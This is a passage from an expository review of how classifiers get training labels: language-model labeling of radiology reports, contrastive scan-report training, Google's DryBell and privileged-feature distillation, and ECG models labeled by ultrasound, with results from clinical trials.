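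The test favored the combined method. Fink and colleagues treated the rules' value as the correct answer wherever it was valid, and two radiologists settled only the 769 fields where the rules had failed. The combined method keeps the rules' valid values, so it was automatically right on about 98% of the fields. An audit of 400 of those fields found no mistakes by the rules, so the reference answers are probably sound. But the score of 0.99 mainly reflects how often the language models could repair a failed field, which was about 88% of the time.

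The combined method labeled all the reports in about one hour, while one radiologist would need about 32 hours. The task was again to copy what the report states, and nobody checked the scans.

### Image models trained on the new labels

Yamagishi and colleagues trained no image model and left the effect of their corrections to future work. Li, Lai and colleagues ran the closest available test, training the same 3D network on CT-RATE with different sets of labels.

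| Source of the training labels | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CT-RATE's own labels | 0.848 |
| DeepSeek | 0.847 |
| Qwen | 0.842 |
| Doubao | 0.849 |
| Average of the three language models | 0.849 |

The choice of labels made almost no difference. The researchers seem to have scored every network against CT-RATE's own labels, which would favor the network trained on them and hide some of the benefit of better labels. But the noise formula also predicts a small effect. Doubao reproduced 93.8% of CT-RATE's positive labels and 98.2% of its negative ones. Even if every difference were a random mistake by one of the labelers, correcting them all would help only about as much as adding 18% more scans. Enlarged lymph nodes would be the most promising finding for a new comparison, since so many of their labels changed.

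Li, Ming and colleagues found a somewhat larger difference on Merlin, the CT collection in which they had compared ways of treating undetermined labels. A network trained on a language model's labels reached an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.858 for the same network trained on the collection's curated labels. They then tested a newer language model on 565 labels that a radiologist had audited. Replacing Doubao with Claude Opus 4.7 and adding six instructions about typical mistakes raised the kappa for present, absent and uncertain from 0.546 to 0.844. They did not retrain the image network on the improved labels, so it is unknown whether those labels would make it more accurate.

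Zhang, Vasudev and colleagues (2026), in *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, had GPT-4o label the reports of 2,097 MIMIC-CXR studies as "diseased" or "no disease". One radiologist labeled 210 of the reports and agreed with GPT-4o on 195, or 92.9%. In 12 of the 15 disagreements, GPT-4o chose "no disease" and the radiologist chose "diseased". The researchers suggest that the radiologist disregarded insignificant abnormalities, but that would mostly lead the radiologist to choose "no disease" where GPT-4o chose "diseased".

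They trained four types of image network on about 1,470 studies and tested them on about 420, repeating this with five random splits. The average AUROC ranged from 0.797 to 0.832. The study has no comparison with CheXpert's labels or hand labels, so it does not show whether GPT-4o's reading helped. The test labels also came from GPT-4o, so if its errors were random, even a flawless image model would score only about 0.92 against them. Most of the gap below 0.92 probably comes from the small training set, since the 2018 Stanford network did little better when trained on only 2,000 X-rays.

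Even a good language model can distort results when it supplies the test labels, and the effect depends on how common the finding is. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulate this for findings present in 10% to 90% of patients. Suppose a labeler is right about 95% of patients with a finding and 95% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the finding, it labels 95 of them positive, along with 45 patients who don't have it. A perfect image model would flag only 95 of those 140 patients, so its sensitivity would appear to be 68%. If half the patients had the finding, its apparent sensitivity would be 95%.

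### Heart labels and measured hearts

In *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*, Li, Dere and colleagues compared report labels with a measurement taken from the image. A program outlined the heart and lungs on 246,904 chest X-rays and divided the width of the heart by the width of the chest. They counted a ratio above 0.55 as an enlarged heart. They then labeled the reports with CheXpert's rules and with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. The last figure in the table is calculated from the paper's other figures.

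| Share of all X-rays | CheXpert's rules | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| High ratio, labeled enlarged | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| High ratio, not labeled enlarged | 13% | 10% |
| Normal ratio, labeled enlarged | 1.4% | about 3.3% |

The rules found about 24% of the hearts that measured as enlarged. Llama found about 43%, including nearly all of those the rules had found. Llama may have done better partly because it received more of the report, since the researchers do not specify which sections each labeler received. About two in five of Llama's additional positives had a normal ratio, but many of these could be hearts just under the cut-off that the radiologist considered enlarged.

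If the errors were unrelated to the image, a model would need about 19 times as many X-rays with the rules' labels as with perfect ones, and about 7 times as many with Llama's. This archive would then be equivalent to about 13,000 perfectly labeled X-rays with the rules' labels and 37,000 with Llama's. The difference would probably matter more to a hospital with a tenth as many X-rays, because additional data improves a model most when data is scarce.

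Even with better reading, the other 57% of enlarged hearts have no positive label. Llama may have overlooked a few, but the reports for most of them probably do not call the heart enlarged, for the reasons Jain and colleagues found in intensive care. An image model trained on either set of labels would still need a lower cut-off, because both sets miss more than half of the enlarged hearts. The measurement is also an imperfect reference, because the program can outline a heart wrongly and a fixed ratio turns borderline hearts into definite cases.

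### Training on scans and reports without labels

Researchers can also skip the labeling step and train directly on pairs of scans and reports, as Gijsen and Ritter did with EEG. The usual method is contrastive training, which became popular with CLIP, a model for photos and captions. As in the EEG study, one network turns scans into vectors and another does the same for reports. Training makes the vectors of a matching scan and report more similar than those of mismatched pairs in the same batch, the group of examples that the networks process together.

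Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between scan $i$ and report $j$, the dot product of their vectors. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the penalty is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term rewards picking the right report for a scan, and the second rewards picking the right scan for a report. If a scan has a similarity of 2 with its own report and similarities of 1 and 0 with two others, its own report gets a probability of $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67$.

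The trained networks can then classify a scan without any labeled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. CT-CLIP, the model that Hamamci and colleagues trained on CT-RATE, compares a scan with two sentences, such as "Consolidation is present." and "Consolidation is not present." If $v$ is the scan's vector and $t_+$ and $t_-$ are the vectors of the two sentences, the probability of consolidation is

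$$p = \frac{e^{v \cdot t_+}}{e^{v \cdot t_+} + e^{v \cdot t_-}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v \cdot (t_+ - t_-)}}.$$

This is the last layer of an ordinary classifier, with $t_+ - t_-$ as its weights. The text network supplies these weights instead of labels, so a user can check for a new finding by typing a new pair of sentences. The exact wording matters, and Hamamci and colleagues chose theirs after comparing seven versions.

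### Contrastive training against report labels

Hamamci and colleagues reported that CT-CLIP's AUROC was 0.102 higher than CT-Net's, an older network they had trained on the CT-RATE labels. They took this to suggest that explicit labels are unnecessary when reports are available. Later results on CT-RATE suggest the opposite.

| Training on CT-RATE | Study | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CT-Net, labels only | Hamamci and colleagues | about 0.63 |
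| CT-CLIP, contrastive only | Hamamci and colleagues | 0.731 |
| Small 3D network, contrastive only | Li, Ming and colleagues | 0.806 |
| The same network, contrastive and labels | Li, Ming and colleagues | 0.848 |
| Small 3D network, labels only | Li, Lai and colleagues | 0.849 to 0.861 |

CT-Net was a weak baseline. A different network trained on labels from the same reports scored more than 20 points higher, so the first comparison mostly measured differences in the networks and how the researchers trained them. Li, Ming and colleagues made the fairest comparison by keeping the data and the network the same. Training the image network on report labels before the contrastive stage added 3.2 points, and using labels in the text network and the shared space added another 1.0.

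The test favors the combined model because it covers the same 18 findings as the model's training labels, so the researchers are generous in calling the model zero-shot. But the combined model also did better than the contrastive-only version on 15 rarer findings for which it had no labels, with an average AUROC of about 0.90 against 0.77. The contrastive-only version was better at finding scans that matched descriptions of severity, texture or earlier surgery, which the 18 labels don't cover. That result is based on a handful of search phrases per category.

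Results from other hospitals have a similar limitation. On RAD-ChestCT, a collection from Duke University, the combined model reached 0.780. Li, Ming and colleagues describe its labels as human-curated, but according to *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes* (2020), a program extracted them from the reports. The test therefore shows that the model transfers to another hospital's reports as well as its scans.

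When a model performs worse at a new hospital, differences in reporting habits may explain much of the drop. At a hospital in Anhui, China, a model trained on Merlin had an AUROC of 0.705 for abdominal scans. Adjusting it to the hospital's scanners raised this to 0.714, while refitting only its last layer to labels from local reports raised it to 0.768. Full retraining on the local data raised it to 0.821. Since the local test labels also come from reports, some of this gain comes from the model learning what these radiologists choose to mention. Language models can label reports cheaply enough to make such retraining practical, but testing against those labels can't show how much of the gain is better diagnosis.

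### Reports that fit more than one patient

Contrastive training penalizes a model for matching a chest X-ray with any report in the batch except the patient's own. A photo caption usually fits only one photo in a batch, but "no pleural effusion" is true of many chest X-rays, so the model is also penalized for correct matches. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*.

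If 32 of the 128 reports in a batch are true of an X-ray, a model that has learned only medical facts cannot tell them apart. It can do no better than give each a probability of 1/32, for a penalty of $\ln 32 = 3.47$. To get a lower penalty, the model has to recognize the patient's own report by something else, such as its wording, or a marker or device on the image.

On MIMIC-CXR, Gao and colleagues found that the zero-shot AUROC rose, peaked and then fell while the training penalty kept improving. Even the peak was well below the score of a classifier that used the same image network but learned from labels. The contrastive model's accuracy at locating an enlarged heart fell from 0.394 at the peak to 0.213 at the end of training, as its attention drifted to markers and devices.

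Large batches make the problem worse. Each training step pushes the model toward all the reports that fit the image, and also toward the patient's own report in particular. Let $B$ be the batch size and $m$ the number of reports in the batch that fit. At the start of training, the squared size of the second push is $B(m-1)/(B-m)$ times that of the first. If a quarter of the reports fit, the ratio is 41 for a batch of 128 and 340 for a batch of 1,024. With the larger batch, the model's AUROC stayed near chance.

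To check that this overlap caused the failures, rather than something else about X-rays, the researchers built an artificial dataset of colored cubes, spheres and cylinders with descriptions that often fit several images. Both failures appeared there too.

Their remedy, CorLIP, counts a report as a match whenever its statements agree with the facts about the image. It largely removed the decline after the peak and made training stable with batches of up to 2,048. A program extracts the facts about each image from its report before training, so CorLIP brings back the labeling rule that contrastive training was meant to avoid.

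## Google classifiers trained with data unavailable in production

In a hospital, the model runs before a radiologist has written the report, but at a web company the missing information often already exists and is too slow, costly or private to use in a live service. *Snorkel DryBell*, by Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, describes how Google engineers used such information to label training data for classifiers that run without it. DryBell is an internal Google system built on Snorkel.

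### Servable and non-servable features

A feature is a piece of information that a model receives as input. It is servable if the production system can supply it for every request within its limits on time and cost, as it can with the words of a headline. Bach and colleagues give several examples of resources that are usually not servable:

- Aggregate statistics, such as monthly totals, say nothing about a website that appeared yesterday.
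- A web crawler has to fetch the page that a post links to, and pages vary in length, while the deployed classifier needs an input of fixed size.
- A large internal model may come with no guaranteed response time, and running it on every request may cost too much.

These limits don't apply to labeling rules, which run offline before training. The rules can therefore use many more signals than the deployed classifier does for the same piece of content.

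### Labeling a headline

Google's real tasks were sensitive, so Bach and colleagues illustrate the system with a made-up task of deciding whether a headline is celebrity news. One example headline links the actor Lori Loughlin's future on a television show to a school bribery scandal.

| Rule | What it reads | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| "Celebrity" if there are gossip words | The headline | Celebrity |
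| "Not celebrity" if there is no person | A model that detects names | Abstains |
| "Celebrity" if a known celebrity appears | A knowledge graph (a database of facts about people and things) | Celebrity |
| "Celebrity" if the linked page mentions many celebrities | A web crawl | Celebrity |

The label model merges these votes as it did for the medical reports. Here, all three rules that vote agree, so the label is "celebrity" with high probability. For a headline about a new Tesla launch, the name detector finds no person, so the second rule votes "not celebrity". The word "reveal" might wrongly trigger the gossip rule, but the second rule outweighs it if the second is more reliable.

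The classifier trained on these labels might receive only the headline. It can learn that actors' names, show titles and words like "scandal" usually come with a "celebrity" label. Once deployed, it scores a new headline without querying the knowledge graph or fetching the linked page.

### What the non-servable rules added

In the first real task, a team expanded its classifier for a category of products to include accessories, which made its old labels obsolete. The engineers wrote eight rules, some of which looked up the names of related products in ten languages. The second task was to detect a new topic, using ten rules based on web addresses, names in the text and a coarse topic model. DryBell labeled 6.5 million examples for the product task and 684,000 for the topic task.

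For the ablation, Bach and colleagues trained the classifiers with and without the non-servable rules. The baseline, whose F1 is set to 100%, is a classifier trained on the task's validation set of about 10,000 hand-labeled examples.

| Training labels | Topics | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Validation set, labeled by hand | 100% | 100% |
| Servable rules only | 86% | 63% |
| Servable and non-servable rules | 118% | 105% |
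| Relative gain from the non-servable rules | 36% | 68% |

The average gain of 52% is relative to classifiers trained with servable rules alone. The full system outperformed the hand-labeled baseline by 18% on topics and 5% on products. Training on the validation set would have worked better than using only the servable rules.

Removing the non-servable rules for the ablation also reduces the total number of rules, so there are fewer votes per example on average and probably more examples with no votes. Some of the gain might have come from adding more good rules, whether or not they were servable.

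On topics, the classifier scored 118%, much better than the 94% for the merged votes it learned from as labels. On products, the classifier scored 105% and the merged votes 103%.

In *Harnessing Organizational Knowledge for Machine Learning*, Ratner and Xia (2019) report that matching the classifiers' accuracy would have taken about 80,000 hand labels for topics and 12,000 for products. The product figure is only slightly larger than the validation set the team already had, and far smaller than the 6.5 million rule labels. If the rules' errors were random, the noise formula would put $a + b$ at about 0.96. Labels that noisy would be almost worthless and could hardly have produced a classifier that beat the baseline. More likely, the live features could predict some of the errors, so more data did not remove them. A poorly chosen cut-off could also have lowered the F1.

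Ratner and Xia describe a third task, detecting certain events in real time. Transfer makes sense here because statistics that accumulate after an event can help label past examples but arrive too late to detect a new one. This task had no hand-labeled training data for comparison, so it doesn't provide evidence that rule labels can match tens of thousands of hand labels.

### Scores relative to a secret baseline

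Google did not publish the data or the absolute scores. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the relative scores mean that the baseline F1 was at most 0.85 for topics and 0.95 for products. The topic classifier could have improved from 0.40 to 0.47 or from 0.80 to 0.94, a difference that would matter greatly to a team deciding whether to deploy it. The relative scores also don't show that the topic classifier was better than the product classifier, because each has its own baseline.

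The results can be compared within each task, where the non-servable rules helped by a wide margin. But nobody outside the company can check whether the remaining mistakes cluster in one language or one kind of website, or whether the hand-labeled test set was sound. The problem is common in this field. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) note in *WRENCH*, a benchmark of 22 datasets, that studies of weak supervision often use private or custom data, which makes their results hard to compare.

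### Traces of the hidden signals

Suppose the headline is "Fans stunned by surprise announcement", and the linked page is about an actor. The web-crawl rule labels it "celebrity", but the same headline could link to a story about a football club. A classifier that reads only the headline, like the X-ray model without the earlier film, can at best learn how often such headlines are about celebrities. Loughlin's name, by contrast, is evidence of what the knowledge graph contains, and the classifier can learn to recognize the name.

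Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, used Amazon's search logs to test how much a student gains from a teacher with features the student lacks. The live model ranked products by the chance of a purchase, using only the query and the product title. A teacher also given data on whether the shopper had clicked on the product scored 2.12 times as high as the ordinary model, but its student scored only 1.08 times as high. A student whose teacher had no extra features scored 1.03 times as high. Data on whether the shopper had put the product in the cart raised the teacher's score to 2.29 but lowered the student's to 1.07.

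Hidden features can still help when they leave no trace, but for a different reason. Yang and colleagues analyze a linear model in which the outcome is the sum of a part due to $d$ live features, an independent part due to hidden features, and noise. Let the hidden part have variance $V$ and the noise $\sigma^2$, and suppose there are $n$ examples with known outcomes and $m$ without. Ignoring constants and a small extra term, the squared error in the live features' estimated weights is

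$$\frac{d(\sigma^2 + V)}{n} \text{ without a teacher}, \qquad \frac{d\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{dV}{n+m} \text{ with one}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $V = 3$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $m = 9{,}000$, the teacher reduces the error by about two-thirds. The student learns its own part more precisely because the teacher accounts for variation that would otherwise look like noise, but it still learns nothing about the hidden part. For this to work, the teacher must also take the live features as input and be trained on some true outcomes.

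A teacher that sees only hidden features can make the student worse. In tests by Yang and colleagues on three public datasets, such a teacher improved the student's ranking score by 7.7% on one but lowered it by 5.4% and 15.0% on the others. Teachers that saw both kinds of feature improved the score on all three. *Privileged Features Distillation at Taobao Recommendations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) explains how this can happen on a shopping site. Customers who spend a long time on a product page are often interested in buying, but customers also spend a long time on the pages of expensive items, which they rarely buy. A teacher that knows the time but not the price will overrate expensive items.

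Taobao used two kinds of features that the live model did not receive. The first was how often a user had recently clicked on items in the same category. Computing these counts for about 100,000 candidate items would take too long, but the live model receives the user's click history and the item's category, which carry much of the same information. The second was the user's behavior on the product page, which does not exist until the user clicks. In live tests, the first kind raised clicks by 5.0% and the second raised the conversion metric by 2.3%.

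### From text posts to image posts

DryBell's rules and classifiers both worked on the same kind of content, but Suri, Chanda and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Organizational Resources to Adapt Models to New Data Modalities*, used the idea to build image classifiers from hand-labeled text at Google. Their running example is a social media application whose moderators can already detect harmful text and image posts and now have to do the same for video, though the experiments go from text to images. Unlike an X-ray, which comes with a report, an image post has no matching text post.

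A company's existing models, databases and statistics, called organizational resources, can describe both text and image posts. For example, they can assign a topic to a post or count how often other users have reported its author. Suri and colleagues used 15 such services to describe text and images with the same features. A program then searched 18 to 26 million hand-labeled text examples per task for feature values that were much more common among positives than negatives, or the reverse, and turned them into rules. The rules labeled more than 7 million images per task. A second method, label propagation, passed labels from text examples to images with similar features. It was too slow for live use, so, like the rules, it was used only to make training labels.

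The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A score of 1 matches the performance of a model trained on hand-labeled images using only general-purpose image features. The last column shows how many hand-labeled images a model with all the shared features needed to beat the combined model.

| Task | Trained on text | Trained on rule-labeled images | Trained on both | Hand-labeled images needed |
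|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.52 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.43 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.03 | 2.42 | 750,000 |

Rule-labeled images were better training data than hand-labeled text on every task, even though there were far fewer of them. Suri and colleagues suspect that the shared features are distributed differently in text and images.

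The saving in hand labels varies widely between tasks. On tasks 3 and 4, about 5,000 hand labels would have been enough to train a better classifier, while the test sets contained 201,000 and 139,000 hand-labeled images. A production team could use a smaller test set but would still need one, so Suri and colleagues expect that deployment will usually take weeks rather than days.

The researchers also simulated non-servable features on task 1. The rules could use every feature, but the deployed model was not given the topic and page-content features. A hand-labeled model with the same restricted inputs then needed 140,000 images to catch up, instead of 60,000. This suggests that the labels from the rules carried some of the information in the withheld features. Another possible explanation is that a model with poorer inputs improves more slowly and so needs more labels to close the same gap.

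Better labels did not always produce a much better classifier. On task 5, label propagation multiplied the labels' recall by 46 but improved the final model by only 5%. Suri and colleagues attribute this to the test set, which may lack the borderline cases that propagation finds. They also warn that automatically mined rules can bias the training data. For instance, a rule based on how often an author has been reported could teach a model to flag posts because of who wrote them rather than what they contain.

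### Later tests at other companies

LinkedIn's job search is the closest successor to DryBell. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (Vasudevan, 2025) describes ten rules that identify badly matched jobs, such as one that compares the job's seniority with the user's. The system sets the rules' weights from 4,500 hand-labeled search results instead of inferring them from how often the rules agree. It uses the rules' combined votes to correct training labels that come from clicks and applications, since people also apply for jobs that don't suit them.

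The new ranking model matched the merged votes 34% to 42% better than before, but this shows only that it had learned those votes. An 11% rise in positive ratings from recruiters is better evidence, because the recruiters' opinions were not part of the labels. Vasudevan notes that the live features only partly match the data the rules use, and plans to make more of the rules able to run in production.

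*CPFD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from ByteDance, reports absolute scores for short-video classifiers trained with the help of hidden features, meaning features the classifiers would not have in production. Some, such as the number of user reports, were unavailable at upload, and others took 3.5 to 9 times as much computation as the classifier itself. F1 rose on all five tasks, by 0.008 to 0.084. In a five-day live test, human reviewers confirmed 28.0% of the videos flagged by the new classifier, compared with 19.8% for the old one. A teacher model with all the hidden features also reached 28.0%. The new classifier could plausibly match the teacher because many of the compute-heavy features came from other models that processed the same videos and text. All the training videos had human labels, so the study measures what hidden features add to human labels but doesn't test whether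 they can replace them.

The benefit can also be very small. In *HME-PFD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether people who click on an advertisement at Meta go on to buy something or install an app. The hidden features included the time people spent on the advertiser's page, and such features are often missing for more than half of the training examples. Compared with training without a teacher, the method reduced the prediction error by 0.06% to 0.09% on one task and 0.25% to 0.42% on another. Xu and colleagues consider even these reductions worthwhile at Meta's scale.

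Large language models are also too slow and expensive to run on everything. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups similar advertisements, has a language model review one from each group and applies its decision to the others. The system reduced the number of reviews by a factor of more than 1,000 and found twice as large a share of the violations as an earlier non-LLM model. The grouping worked better when it compared advertisements across text and images than when it used only one kind of data.

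## Labels taken from a second instrument

Labels can also come from another instrument's measurement, without using text. That removes two of the main problems with radiology reports, omissions and hedged wording. It is still uncertain how much one instrument's data can reveal about what another instrument measured.

At the Mayo Clinic, ultrasound supplied the labels for a model that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. An ultrasound scan shows directly how well the heart pumps, while an ECG contains only indirect evidence. At MIT, a camera supplied the labels for a model that reads radio reflections. That model has an advantage over the camera because radio waves pass through walls that block the camera's view.

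### Finding a weak heart from its electrical activity

The ejection fraction is the percentage of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A value of 50% or more is generally normal. A very low value raises the risk of heart failure and sudden death. It may cause no symptoms, but doctors can treat it once they find it. Measuring it usually requires an ultrasound scan and a trained operator, whereas an ECG needs only ten seconds of recording from electrodes on the skin.

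Experts could not easily label ECGs for this purpose by eye, because the signs of a weak heart are often too subtle to see. Physics World describes a test on a broader task, in which 13 cardiologists looked for structural heart disease in 3,200 ECGs. They were 64% accurate, while a model called EchoNext flagged 77% of the problems.

Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, took their labels from ultrasound instead. Their labeling rule is a single comparison:

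$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the ejection fraction is 35\% or lower} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The details are in a patent application, *Ecg-based Cardiac Ejection-fraction Screening* (Attia, Friedman and colleagues, 2020). The researchers chose an ejection fraction of 35% as the cutoff because important treatment decisions depend on it. They paired each patient's ECG with an ultrasound from within 14 days, and in 89% of cases the two were at most a day apart. Many ultrasound records contained several values for the ejection fraction, so they used the one from the first available method on a fixed list, which began with three-dimensional ultrasound and ended with a visual estimate.

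The end model was a convolutional network, a type of neural network often used for images. It received each ECG as a grid of 12 channels by 5,000 measurements. The researchers trained it on data from 35,970 patients, tuned it on 8,989 and tested it on 52,870. On the test patients, its AUROC was 0.93. At the chosen cut-off, it identified 86.3% of patients with a low ejection fraction (its sensitivity) and correctly ruled it out in 85.7% of the others (its specificity).

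Only 7.8% of the test patients had a low ejection fraction, so most of the patients the network flagged did not have one. Of the 10,544 flagged patients, 34% had an ejection fraction of 35% or lower, 30% had a mildly reduced one and 37% a normal one.

### Beyond the Mayo Clinic

Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested a later version of the model on 13,960 patients from four other US institutions. This version uses a threshold of 40%, in line with current treatment guidelines. It had an AUROC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%, nearly the same as at the Mayo Clinic. The two middle rows of the table are calculated from the study's other figures.

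| Ejection fraction on ultrasound | Patients | Share flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% or lower | 545 | 92% |
| Above 30%, up to 40% | 551 | 77% |
| Above 40%, below 50% | 924 | 51% |
| 50% or higher | 11,940 | 14% |

The training labels showed only which side of the threshold a heart was on, but the weaker the heart, the more likely the model was to flag the patient, as one would expect if it had learned to recognize signs of the underlying disease. Still, more than three-quarters of the false alarms came from patients with a normal ejection fraction, because there were so many of them.

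The device also rejected 2,040 of the original 16,000 recordings, mostly because of how the ECG machines had filtered the signal. Counting each rejection as a wrong answer lowers sensitivity to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. Anumana, which licensed the model from Mayo, paid for the study, and several of the researchers could profit from sales. The US Food and Drug Administration used the results when it cleared the device.

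Other models of this kind have similar accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (2026) combines five external tests with a total of 101,875 patients, including the test by Carter and colleagues. The pooled sensitivity was 0.86 and the pooled specificity was 0.79.

### False alarms that later came true

Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings. Attia and colleagues followed patients whose first ultrasound showed a normal ejection fraction and who later had at least one more ultrasound.

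| | Flagged by the model | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,335 | 11,515 |
| Low ejection fraction on a later ultrasound | 147 (11.0%) | 302 (2.6%) |
| Median follow-up | 3.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Estimated share affected within ten years | 20.8% | 4.4% |

After adjustment for age and sex, flagged patients developed a low ejection fraction at about four times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0).

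The ECG must have contained some information about the patient's future that the first ejection fraction label did not, because the two groups would have developed the condition at the same rate if the false alarms had been random mistakes. The network could not have learned the outcomes directly, because the researchers did not use the later ultrasounds for training.

Attia and colleagues suggest that diseases of the heart muscle change its electrical activity before they noticeably weaken its pumping. Scar tissue, for example, affects how electrical signals travel through the heart. The network would have learned these electrical changes from patients whose hearts were already weak, and would then flag anyone else whose ECG showed them. A model can therefore detect a disease earlier than the instrument that supplied its labels, even though that instrument measures pumping far more accurately.

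Another possible explanation for the result is that the flagged patients had weaker hearts from the beginning. The model flags more patients as the ejection fraction falls, so those it flagged in the normal group probably had values closer to 50% than the others did, and some may have had mildly weak hearts whose ejection fraction the ultrasound overestimated. The researchers did not adjust for the initial ejection fraction.

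The model may also partly detect general poor health. High blood pressure, diabetes and an earlier heart attack can all affect the ECG and make heart failure more likely. *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* (Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025) followed 832 patients in London with a normal ejection fraction, using a version of the Mayo model that needs only one ECG channel. Within two years, 20.4% of the patients it flagged had died, compared with 9.6% of the others. The hazard ratio for death was 2.28 before adjustment and 1.59 after adjustment for age, other illnesses and the measured ejection fraction. Age and known illnesses therefore explain part of the association, and unrecorded illnesses could explain more. The Mayo hazard ratio of 4.1 might well shrink in the same way.

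Doctors usually repeat an ultrasound for a reason, such as new symptoms, so the patients in the table probably have higher ten-year risks than all patients with a normal first scan. It is harder to tell whether this selection affects the ratio of risks between the two groups.

Some evidence suggests that the model does more than recognize an obvious ECG abnormality. *Detection and prognostic stratification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026) used a similar model on patients who all had left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring that often accompanies a weak heart. Among patients whose ejection fraction was still above 40%, those the model rated high-risk were more likely to see it drop to 40% or below later. The block could not explain this difference, because both groups had it.

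### The EAGLE trial

All the training labels came from patients whose doctors had ordered an ultrasound, but a screening tool is most useful for people whose doctors see no need for one. These people may differ from the patients in the training data, and their ECGs have no labels to check the model against. A randomized trial can test whether the model still works for them.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the EAGLE trial, which randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to receive the model's results or to continue with usual care. The teams' clinicians ordered ECGs for 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure, for their usual reasons. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, when the model flagged a patient, the clinician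 received an email suggesting an ultrasound, and further emails if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason for declining.

The main outcome was a new diagnosis of an ejection fraction of 50% or lower within 90 days.

| | Usual care | With the model's results |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,068 | 11,573 |
| New diagnosis, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 14.5% | 19.5% |
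| Ultrasound, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Ultrasound, flagged patients | 38.1% | 49.6% |

The tool led to about five additional diagnoses per 1,000 patients (p = 0.007). The total number of ultrasounds did not increase significantly, because the tool flagged only 6% of patients. But half of the flagged patients did not have an ultrasound even when their clinicians received the result, so the trial does not show how many more cases the tool could have found.

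The trial's outcome includes mildly reduced ejection fractions as well as the severe cases that the original model was trained to detect. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* gives results for a stricter limit of 40%. Clinicians found an ejection fraction that low in 0.6% of patients under usual care and 0.9% with the tool.

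The same analysis makes it possible to estimate what the additional ultrasounds found. Under usual care, 22.7% of the flagged patients who had an ultrasound had an ejection fraction of 40% or lower. With the tool, clinicians scanned more of the flagged patients, and the share was 22.1%. As a fraction of all flagged patients, the cases found rose from $0.381 \times 0.227 = 8.6\%$ to $0.496 \times 0.221 = 11.0\%$. If the flagged patients in the two groups were otherwise alike, about one in five of the additional ultrasounds found a low ejection fraction:

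$$\frac{0.1096 - 0.0865}{0.496 - 0.381} = 0.20.$$

For comparison, about 3% of all ultrasounds under usual care did so. The model therefore seems to have found weak hearts in patients whom clinicians would not otherwise have sent for a scan, which is good evidence that it works on patients unlike those it was trained on.

### Later trials and everyday use

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of a similar tool for hospital inpatients. A review, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026), compares this trial with EAGLE. The inpatient tool also led to more diagnoses, but mainly because doctors on other wards asked cardiologists to see the flagged patients. The number of ultrasounds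 did not rise, but more of them showed a problem. The review notes that neither trial could show whether earlier diagnosis keeps patients out of the hospital or helps them live longer.

A much larger British trial found no overall benefit. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026), 96 primary care practices received stethoscopes that record heart sounds and one ECG channel for 15 seconds, while another 109 continued as usual. Software checks each recording for a low ejection fraction, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the practices with the stethoscopes was 0.94 times the rate in the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

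The stethoscope captures less information than a full ECG. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* reports an AUROC of 0.85 for detecting a low ejection fraction. But the main reason for the result was probably that doctors seldom used the device. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) reports that many did not use it consistently. The practices had 701,933 registered patients and recorded 12,725 examinations, fewer than two per 100 patients, so even a perfect detector would have had little effect on the total.

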